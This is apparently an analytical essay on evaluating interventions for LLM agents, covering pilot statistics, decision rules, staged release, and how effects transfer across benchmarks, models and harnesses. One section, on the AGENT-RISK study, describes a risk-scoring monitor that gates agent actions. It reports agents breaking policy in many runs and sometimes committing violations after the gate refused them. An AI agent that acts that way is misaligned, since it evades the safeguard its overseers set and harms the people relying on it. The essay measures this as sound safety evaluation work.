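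The confidence level doesn't have to be 95%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives a version of the formula for other levels. At 80% confidence, the limit from 75 clean runs is about 2.1%.

The rarer the harm, the more trials a test needs to detect it, and the number soon becomes impractical. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that a test needs 299 trials to have less than a 5% chance of missing a harm that occurs in 1% of trials. For a harm that occurs once in 10,000 trials, it would need about 30,000. Kaur concludes that below a certain rate, no practical test can certify safety by finding no harm, so other kinds of evidence are needed. For an agent, this could be proof that it has no permission to perform the harmful action.

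### A rule with limits on both harm and success

*AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows how a rule declared in advance can work for a forced retry. The agent worked in a command-line sandbox while a second model scored the risk of each action. A gate refused any action that scored above a threshold and let the agent try something else. The team would approve a gate only if the one-sided 95% upper bound on policy violations was at most 25% of runs and the one-sided 95% lower bound on task success was at least 37%.

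The team first tried to decide from records of 7,200 runs without a gate alone. Runs in which the gate would never have acted needed no further work. But the records didn't show what the agent would have done after a refusal, so the violation rate could be anywhere from 24% to 35% with a lenient gate and from 10% to 45% with a strict one. The team couldn't decide on either gate from these ranges.

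The researchers then used saved states to rerun only the runs that each gate would have interrupted. This gave violation rates of 27.9% for the lenient gate and 15.8% for the strict one. Live tests gave 28.8% and 16.5%, and led to the same decisions to reject the lenient gate and approve the strict one. The reruns used about half as many agent calls as a live test large enough to reach both decisions reliably. This comparison was made afterwards and doesn't count the calls used to produce the original records.

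The rule has three possible outcomes (approve, reject and undecided) and specifies what evidence would resolve an undecided result. Counting every refusal as the end of the run would have led to the wrong decision here. It put the lenient gate's violation rate at 24.45%, just under the ceiling, because it left out the violations that agents sometimes committed after being refused.

An absolute ceiling can also reject an intervention that reduces harm. Without any gate, the agent broke the policy in about 34% of runs. The lenient gate would have reduced that to 29%, but it still failed the rule. Rejecting the gate is sensible if the alternative is to keep the agent out of use or install the strict gate. If the ungated agent is already in use and no better gate is available, rejecting the lenient one leaves users worse off. A team should decide whether its limit applies to the level of harm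 or to the change in harm from the intervention.

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a company could pick a margin that favours approval, and recommend declaring the whole rule before reading the results. Their tests used cooperative agents from one model family, mostly in one sandbox, so the reduction in agent calls may differ in other settings.

### When the result is inconclusive

Most 50-task pilots of a modest intervention will end without a clear answer. The ALFWorld pilot was inconclusive unless the team had already decided that a disruption is at least twice as bad as a missed recovery.

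The team can extend the pilot if it planned the extension beforehand and uses a stricter significance cutoff, about 0.03 at each of two looks when the batches are the same size. *Operon-S1* has a rule of this kind that gives a version with a borderline result a second round of runs and combines both rounds in the analysis. The European Medicines Agency warns that changing the sample size partway through a non-inferiority trial can greatly inflate the error rate unless the analysis allows for it. Extending is worthwhile if a few hundred more tasks would resolve the remaining uncertainty. If detecting the gain would take thousands, the gain may not justify running them.

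Another option is to restrict the intervention, for example to one type of task, later steps or cases where the detector is very confident. *Learn then Bet* (2026) learns rules for triggering interventions with a guaranteed limit on how often they fire when they shouldn't. Preventing these unneeded interventions also prevents any disruption they would have caused, but the paper notes that its guarantees don't cover what happens after an intervention. A team that chooses a restriction based on where the pilot went well needs to test it on new tasks, because with only nine disruptions, some restriction will always seem to remove most of them.

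The team can also release the intervention in stages. A cautious release starts by running the detector on live traffic without intervening, to measure how often it would fire on runs that succeed anyway. The team then turns the intervention on for a random 10% of runs and keeps the rest as a baseline. If the agent normally succeeds 60% of the time, about 25 runs with the intervention are enough to detect a 26-point drop with 80% power, but detecting a 5-point drop takes nearly 700. A service with 1,000 runs a day would collect that many in a week. The team should write down in advance what result would make it turn the intervention off, and should keep a small baseline group even after full release.

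Staged release puts real users at risk, so it suits interventions whose potential damage is small and easy to repair. It is a poor way to test, for example, whether a warning makes an agent delete things.

### Lenient and strict rules

The case for a lenient margin is strongest when failures do a lot of damage and the team can switch the intervention off in seconds. Keeping the baseline also carries a risk, because the team may miss an improvement. In the ALFWorld pilot, the agent failed so often that the intervention could lower its success rate by at most 10.7 points. Suppose the team had no prior view about the effect and assumed the worst about repeated tasks. Averaged over all the effects consistent with the data, it would lose about 0.7 points of success by wrongly deploying and forgo about 5.3 by wrongly holding back. On those figures, waiting for 95% confidence is hard to justify.

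*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* makes a related argument against excessive caution. Worst-case limits can backfire when they are used in later calculations, and the paper recommends stating the uncertainty openly instead. For instance, a team that multiplies the 4% upper limit on the firing rate by the harm from a disruption will reject interventions that almost never fire.

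The main argument for a strict rule is that a team should start from earlier results rather than from no prior view. Vasudev and colleagues measured success rates for four variants of the intervention, each with three agents on three benchmarks. Of the 36 rates, only nine were above the baseline, all on ALFWorld and by at most 2.8 points, while eleven were at least 10 points below it. Many of the smaller differences could be noise, but the results are still a reason to expect the next generic warning to help a little at best, and to worry about a large loss. A team that tests many interventions under a lenient rule will also approve many useless ones, each of which adds cost and makes the agent harder to understand.

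A positive estimate of Δ and a staged release seem sufficient for a reversible intervention on an agent that usually fails. If the agent usually succeeds, the intervention could turn more successes into failures, so the team should require a lower bound on Δ above zero, or a non-inferiority limit that is small compared with the expected benefit. If the agent can do permanent damage, no success rate from a 50-task pilot should be enough on its own.

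## Whether pilot estimates carry over to other tasks, models and settings

A pilot tests an intervention on one set of tasks, with one model in one harness. Teams usually want to apply the result more widely, for example to harder tasks, a newer model or another product. Putting a new failure rate into the break-even formula without running a new pilot often gives an unreliable answer, because recovery and disruption rates also change between settings. A team can sometimes correct for part of this change.

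### The transfer argument

The argument for reusing a pilot's rates has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The pilot measures the recovery rate r and the disruption rate d.
2. Both rates will be the same in the new setting.
3. Only the failure rate p will differ, and the team can measure it there by running the agent without the intervention.
4. The net effect in the new setting will therefore be p·r − (1 − p)·d, and the team should deploy if p is above d/(r + d).

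The argument is valid, but its weak premise is that r and d stay the same in the new setting. A small pilot also measures r and d poorly, but more tasks would fix that, and baseline runs in the new setting need fairly few resources.

Epidemiologists have studied the same assumption. In *The choice of effect measure for binary outcomes*, Huitfeldt, Goldstein and Swanson (2016) consider a drug that has been tested in a trial in one population and is about to be introduced in another, where only the risk without the drug is known. They define the probability that a person who would have fallen ill without the drug still falls ill with it, and the probability that a person who would have stayed well without the drug still stays well with it. If we read "ill" as "fails the task", these probabilities are 1 − r and 1 − d.

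Holding these two quantities constant has advantages over assuming that a treatment always changes the risk by the same number of points or by the same ratio. The predictions stay between 0% and 100%, and they allow for a treatment that helps one population and harms another. In an example from Huitfeldt and colleagues, a treatment prevents 95% of the cases that would otherwise occur and causes illness in 1% of the people who would have stayed well. It roughly doubles a 0.5% risk and cuts a 5% risk by about three quarters. An intervention with the same rates would harm an agent that fails once in 200 runs and greatly help one that fails once in 20.

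The assumption may still be false for a particular intervention. The recovery rate, r, averages over every kind of failure, and the disruption rate averages over every kind of success. Suppose a warning fixes 60% of formatting mistakes and none of the failures caused by missing knowledge. If the two kinds of failure are equally common, r is 30%. If only one failure in ten is a formatting mistake, r is 6%, even though the warning still fixes 60% of formatting mistakes.

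Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, call an effect transportable if stated assumptions justify carrying it from an experiment to a population that researchers can only observe. They criticize the literature for mostly listing reasons a result might not carry over and rarely stating the assumptions under which it would. They propose a selection diagram, which maps the causes of the outcome and marks those that differ between the two populations. For an agent, a team would mark whatever has changed, such as the model, the harness or the mix of tasks, then ask whether it can measure and adjust for each marked cause.

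When Vasudev and colleagues proposed the pilot, they doubted that rates from one kind of task would hold for another. A larger study has since made it possible to test how well the rates carry over between several kinds of task.

### One harness change on seven benchmarks

In December 2026, Jin and colleagues published a comparison of agents on nine benchmarks, with four models, four harnesses, three budgets and four advice conditions (no written advice or one of three advice texts). They changed one factor at a time on the same tasks and repeated most runs three times. The comparison includes more than 700,000 runs, so its rates are far more precise than those from any 50-task pilot.

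One of the changes was to add error feedback and up to three retries to a harness that already told the agent how to format its answers and actions. For the seven benchmarks with pass-or-fail scoring that the team compared, the counts of recoveries and disruptions give these rates:

| Benchmark | Task | p | r | d | Break-even p* | Net effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | Answer from a supplied passage | 23.8% | 21.5% | 1.3% | 5.6% | +4.1 |
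| UCSB SOP | Follow a written procedure | 35.8% | 8.8% | 4.6% | 34.4% | +0.2 |
| HotPotQA, passages supplied | Combine facts from passages | 41.1% | 5.0% | 3.3% | 39.9% | +0.1 |
| LiveMath | Multiple-choice mathematics | 58.1% | 11.8% | 17.7% | 60.0% | −0.5 |
| SimpleQA | Recall a fact | 66.9% | 3.8% | 8.3% | 68.7% | −0.2 |
| Spreadsheet | Edit a workbook | 70.9% | 11.0% | 10.2% | 48.3% | +4.8 |
| HotPotQA, search | Find and combine facts | 72.9% | 7.3% | 11.1% | 60.2% | +2.3 |

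The highest recovery rate is almost six times the lowest, and the highest disruption rate is about 14 times the lowest. The break-even failure rate ranges from 6% to 69%.

Suppose a team had tested the richer harness on SQuAD and wanted to use it for the factual questions in SimpleQA. The transfer argument would combine SQuAD's rates with SimpleQA's failure rate:

0.669 × 21.5% − 0.331 × 1.3% = 14.4% − 0.4%, or about +14 points

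The observed effect was −0.2 points, so the team would have gained nothing, even though the 67% failure rate was far above the 6% break-even rate and appeared to leave a large safety margin.

The results differ because the agent failed for different reasons. On SQuAD, many runs failed because the agent gave its answer in the wrong format, and asking for the right format fixed them. On SimpleQA, the agent usually didn't know the fact, and asking again can't supply it.

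SQuAD and SimpleQA are an extreme pair, so a broader test applies each benchmark's rates to each of the other six. The resulting 42 predictions miss the observed net effect by almost 5 points on average. Reusing the first benchmark's net effect, without adjusting for the new benchmark's failure rate p, misses by 2.6 points, and predicting no effect misses by 1.8. Adjusting for p therefore made the predictions worse, and the ranking of the three methods is the same with SQuAD left out.

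Part of the reason is chance. An intervention that does nothing has a break-even rate, p*, equal to the agent's own failure rate, p, so its recovery and disruption rates are misleading when p changes. In four of the seven rows, p and p* are within two points of each other. On SimpleQA, the richer harness asks again only if the answer is missing or badly formatted, so most of the 365 recoveries and 396 disruptions are probably ordinary differences between runs. Jin and colleagues didn't measure how much scores vary between identical runs in this comparison, so the exact number due to chance is unknown.

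The two HotPotQA rows use the same 300 questions. In one version the agent receives the relevant passages along with some irrelevant ones, and in the other it has to search Wikipedia. Switching to search raised d from 3.3% to 11.1% and the break-even rate from 40% to 60%. A team that knew only that both tasks were "HotPotQA" would have no reason to expect this difference.

The table is an imperfect test of the transfer argument because the richer harness does different things on different benchmarks. For example, it asks for a missing answer on SQuAD and returns program errors on Spreadsheet. Some of the variation in r and d may therefore come from differences in the intervention rather than the tasks. But a team that deploys "error feedback with three retries" across several products faces the same problem, because the same harness setting will produce different messages in each.

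Even testing several benchmarks may not show how an intervention will perform on the next one. If the seven net effects were a random sample from a normal distribution, a 95% prediction interval for the next benchmark would be about −4 to +7 points. But the same harness change raised the average score by 42 points on Amazon SOP, a long inspection procedure that the table omits because its scoring gives partial credit. The plainer harness ended the run after a single invalid action, while the richer one let the agent correct it.

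### Changing the model

The SQuAD results also differ greatly between models, which the pooled figures don't show. Jin and colleagues report results separately for Qwen3.5-9B, the smallest of the four models, and subtracting these from the totals gives the combined results for the other three.

| Models on SQuAD | Baseline failures | Recovery rate r | Disruption rate d | Net change in successful runs |
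|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1,395 of 3,600 | about 45% | about 0.5% | about +610 |
| Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-sol | 2,037 of 10,800 | about 6% | about 1.5% | about −14 |

The whole gain came from one model, Qwen3.5-9B. In a pilot with that model, the recovery rate would have been about eight times the average for the other three, with the same questions and the same change to the harness. The other models usually followed the format already, so the retries had little to fix.

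The study also includes a case in which changing the model caused severe damage. An automatic method wrote advice for HotPotQA by running Qwen3.5-9B on training questions and keeping the changes that improved its score. The researchers then gave the finished text to all four models. With passages supplied and the plainer harness, it had these effects:

- Sonnet 4.6 gained 2.0 points.
- Sonnet 5 lost 0.4 points.
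- Qwen3.5-9B lost 15.3 points.
- GPT-5.6-sol lost 48.4 points, falling from 62.0% to 13.6%.

GPT-5.6-sol could still answer the questions, since a correct answer appeared somewhere in 74.1% of its responses with the advice, compared with 76.8% without it. But the advice led it to fill the answer field with a worksheet of extracted facts, which the grader marked wrong. The richer harness didn't help (the score there was 12.2%), because the worksheet was in the right place and raised no error.

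Jin and colleagues say the advice overfits the model it was built on. That may explain why GPT-5.6-sol did so badly, but not why the advice also harmed Qwen3.5-9B, the model it was built on, on these test questions. A team needs to test advice on new tasks even if it plans to keep the same model.

The generic rollback described earlier also disrupted MiniMax-M2.1 far more often than GLM-4.7, although the two agents had similar baseline success rates on HotPotQA. A new model's failure rate is therefore a poor guide to how it will react to an interruption.

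### Changing the harness

Sometimes an intervention stops being useful because another part of the system does the same job. On SQuAD, an 18-word instruction to give the shortest answer found in the passage raised Qwen3.5-9B's score by 66.2 points in a minimal harness. The gain was 18.4 points in a harness that specified the answer format, and 2.2 points in one that also prompted the model again when the format was wrong.

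Without the instruction, 96% of the model's responses in the minimal harness contained the correct answer, but they often failed the grader's exact match because they gave it in a full sentence. The instruction and the better harnesses fixed the same problem, so a team that had already installed one had little to gain from the other. The remaining gain also depended on the model. With GPT-5.6-sol, the instruction still added 17.7 points in the harness with retries.

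A pilot can also show harm that disappears when the harness changes. Another piece of advice lowered Qwen3.5-9B's score by 22.0 points on the search version of HotPotQA, because the agent repeated badly formed actions until it ran out of turns. Once the harness reported those errors, the same advice raised the score by 1.7 points. A team that piloted the advice in the plainer harness would have been right to reject it then, but the result would no longer have applied after the upgrade.

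Some gains do carry over to other harnesses. On UCSB SOP, the agent sometimes made a payment without meeting a required condition. This caused no error, so the richer harness had no error to report. Advice to check the condition raised the agent's score by 13 to 15 points in each of the first three harnesses, but by less than 4 in the fourth, which added a round of reflection and revision.

Jin and colleagues counted how often each pattern occurred among 96 combinations of model, benchmark and advice. In the minimal harness, 31 combinations gained at least 5 points. With error feedback and retries, 12 of the 31 gains stayed within 5 points of their original size, 18 shrank by at least 5 points, and one turned into a loss of at least 5 points. All 18 that shrank were on three benchmarks where format or interface problems accounted for much of the low score in the minimal harness. The count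 may therefore overstate how often gains shrink in systems that already handle formatting well.

### The same benchmark in different studies

Failure rates on the same benchmark can differ widely between studies. On ALFWorld, Qwen-3-8B completed 10.7% of household tasks in the pilot by Vasudev and colleagues, while Qwen3-14B completed 81.3% in the study by Xiao and colleagues when its observations were correct. The second model was larger, but it also had up to 64 actions instead of 15, a different harness and a different selection of tasks, and nobody has separated the effects of these differences.

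Applying the first study's rates to the second study's failure rate gives 0.187 × 12% − 0.813 × 56%, a predicted loss of about 43 points from rollback. Nobody has tested rollback in that setup, but the prediction is not credible because the 56% disruption rate came from about 16 successes by an agent that almost always failed. Those successes are very different from the successes of an agent that reliably completes four tasks in five.

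Repeating a pilot in the same setup is a much less demanding test. Xiao and colleagues measured the effect of refreshing observations in two separate groups of tasks, with the same model and harness. When observations were out of date, refreshing them gained 6.6 points in the first group and 4.0 in the second. When observations were correct, the effect was −3.8 points in the first group and 0.0 in the second. These differences between groups are well within sampling error for groups of about 100 tasks, so they are not evidence that the true effect differed. In both groups, refreshing did better when observations were out of date than when they were correct, and this sort of finding seems most likely to hold for other tasks.

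The share of runs with out-of-date observations matters at least as much. If refreshing raises success by 6.6 points when observations are out of date and lowers it by 3.8 points when they are correct, then refreshing in every run raises overall success only when more than about 37% of runs have out-of-date observations, a share that a working product would rarely reach.

### Evidence from public programmes

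Economists have more experience with this problem because they often test a programme in one place and then expand it. In *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation*, Allcott (2015) examined 111 randomised trials of an energy conservation programme run by the company Opower, covering 8.6 million US households. Predictions based on the first 10 sites substantially overstated the programme's effect at the next 101, even though the predictions used detailed household data.

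The early sites were not typical. Utilities in more environmentalist areas were more likely to adopt the programme, and their customers responded to it more strongly. Utilities also started with the households that used the most energy, so the effect fell as they expanded to others. Allcott concludes that predictions can remain biased even after many replications if the sites are all selected in the same way.

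An agent team can easily make the same mistake. The product group that volunteers for a pilot may be the one that has the most trouble with the failures that the intervention fixes. The tasks may come from a list of complaints, or from the logs that inspired the intervention. Drawing tasks at random from the traffic the intervention will handle avoids this, and takes little work if the logs already exist.

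*How Much Can We Generalize From Impact Evaluations?* (Vivalt, 2020) compared results across many development programmes and found that their effects varied greatly. Programmes run by governments had smaller effects than those run by academics or charities, even after accounting for sample size. An intervention on an LLM agent could similarly have a smaller effect once its designers, who ran the pilot and fixed bugs as they appeared, hand it to another team. The comparison is only suggestive, because software, unlike a training course for teachers, can be copied exactly.

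Characteristics of the studies explained an appreciable part of the variation that Vivalt found, so adjusting estimates for them may help. However, a World Bank blog post on an earlier version of Allcott's paper points out that adjustment removes bias only if researchers have measured all the characteristics that matter, which is notoriously hard. Opower's predictions were still too high even though its data described each household in detail.

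### Reweighting to the deployment mix

If a team knows which kinds of failure an intervention fixes, it can replace the assumption of a constant r with a weaker one. It divides the pilot's failures into groups, or strata, measures r in each, and averages these rates according to how common each group is in deployment:

r in deployment = sum over groups of (share of deployment failures in the group × r for the group)

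A visible error signal is a promising way to define the groups. Jin and colleagues checked Qwen3.5-9B's failed runs in the plainer harness for signs of trouble, such as a rejected action, a program error or a missing answer. They did this without looking at the results from the richer harness. On several benchmarks, failures with a signal were much more likely to recover than those without one.

The two versions of HotPotQA make a good example because the correct result is known. Suppose the team pilots on the search version and wants to predict the result on the version with passages supplied.

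| | Search (pilot) | Passages supplied (deployment) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of failures with a signal | 51% | 3% |
| Recovery rate with a signal | 24.2% | 63.5% |
| Recovery rate without a signal | 1.5% | 1.8% |
| Overall recovery rate | 13.1% | 3.7% |

The team can measure the 3% from baseline runs alone, before trying the intervention in the new setting. Reweighting the pilot's rates then gives

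0.03 × 24.2% + 0.97 × 1.5% = about 2.2%

The adjusted estimate is much closer to the true 3.7% than the unadjusted estimate of 13.1%. The estimated recovery rate for failures with a signal was badly wrong (24.2% instead of 63.5%), but that made little difference because such failures were rare in the new setting.

The prediction of the net effect improved less. Qwen3.5-9B failed about 46% of the time with passages supplied, and its disruption rate in the search version was about 2.9%. From these figures, the predicted effect was a gain of 4.4 points without reweighting and a loss of 0.6 points with it. The observed effect was a gain of about 1.2 points. The reweighted prediction was closer but had the wrong sign because the disruption rate also changed, falling to about 1%. A team that adjusts r should therefore look for features of successful runs that predict disruption, such as whether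 the agent answered immediately, and use them to adjust d.

Reweighting depends on several assumptions:

- Within each group, the intervention has the same recovery or disruption rate in both settings.
- The team can sort baseline runs into the groups in the same way in both settings.
- The pilot includes every group that occurs in deployment.

Reweighting can make a prediction worse if the rates within the groups differ between tasks. On SQuAD, Qwen3.5-9B recovered from 76.9% of failures with a signal and 1.3% of those without. Signals appeared in 57% of failures on SQuAD and 79% on Spreadsheet. Reweighting SQuAD's rates to Spreadsheet's mix raises the predicted recovery rate for Spreadsheet from 45% to 61%, but the actual rate was 21%. A missing answer tag is easy to correct, while an error in a program that edits a workbook often isn't the only thing wrong. On Spreadsheet, the agent repaired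 about two thirds of the errors it responded to, but only about a fifth of those runs ended with a correct workbook.

Reweighting doesn't work when a group is absent from the pilot, because there is no rate for that group to reweight. In the programming benchmark BigCodeBench, all 377 recorded failures had a signal, and 3.2% recovered. If a team applied this result to HotPotQA with passages supplied, where 97% of failures have no signal, the overall recovery rate could be anything from 0.1% to 97%. Software that replaces the missing rate with an average will still produce a precise-looking number. The team can avoid this by collecting pilot runs for the missing group, or by leaving the intervention off for that group until it has some.

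Dividing a small pilot into groups also leaves few runs in each. If 24 baseline failures split evenly between runs with and without a signal, and the intervention recovers three of the 12 with one, the 95% interval for that group's recovery rate is 9% to 53%. A 50-task pilot can support grouping by only about one or two features, chosen in advance.

More detailed features might predict recovery better. Jin and colleagues trained a classifier on the agent's behaviour in the two plainer harnesses, including how many tokens and turns it used and how it failed. The classifier predicted which failures would recover with an AUROC of 0.945, compared with 0.796 for a predictor that used only the benchmark. The 0.945 is optimistic because the classifier had access to several earlier runs of the same task. Two rules that chose an intervention for each task from its description scored 39.4% and 40.1%,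 lower than the 45.3% from always using one good configuration.

### When to repeat a pilot

A change of model is the clearest reason to repeat a pilot. Jin and colleagues recommend treating written advice as validated only for the model and harness it was tested on, retesting it against no advice after an upgrade to either, and removing it if it no longer helps. The same reasoning applies to warnings and rollbacks. A newer model may correct more of its own errors, leaving fewer failures for the intervention to fix, or it may react badly to a message the old model ignored.

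Pilot estimates may not carry over after a harness change that affects how the agent gets feedback or how long it can work. A new answer format, clearer error messages, automatic retries or a different step limit can each change which failures remain. An updated detector also needs a new pilot, even if the warning text stays the same, because it will interrupt different runs.

A new type of task needs its own pilot unless the team has a specific reason to expect the same failures. For harder tasks of the same type, reweighting may be enough to decide whether the intervention is worth testing, but it is a weak basis for deploying without a test, because rates carried over poorly even between the two versions of HotPotQA.

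The team can also get warning of a change without a full pilot if it keeps a small baseline group and tracks the failure rate and the share of failures with a visible signal. In the published ALFWorld setup, the break-even failure rate was 82%. If r and d had stayed constant, the intervention would have become harmful once the agent's success rate rose from 11% to more than 18%, and a model upgrade could easily produce an improvement of that size. A change in the kinds of failure is also a reason to retest, even if the total number stays the same.

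A repeat pilot can start small if the main worry is serious damage. With a drop like GPT-5.6-sol's, from 62.0% to 13.6%, 20 matched pairs would include about ten disruptions. Confirming after every upgrade that a small gain persists takes far more tasks. If the gain doesn't justify running that many, switching the intervention off after an upgrade may be the better default, since the old pilot no longer provides much evidence for keeping it.
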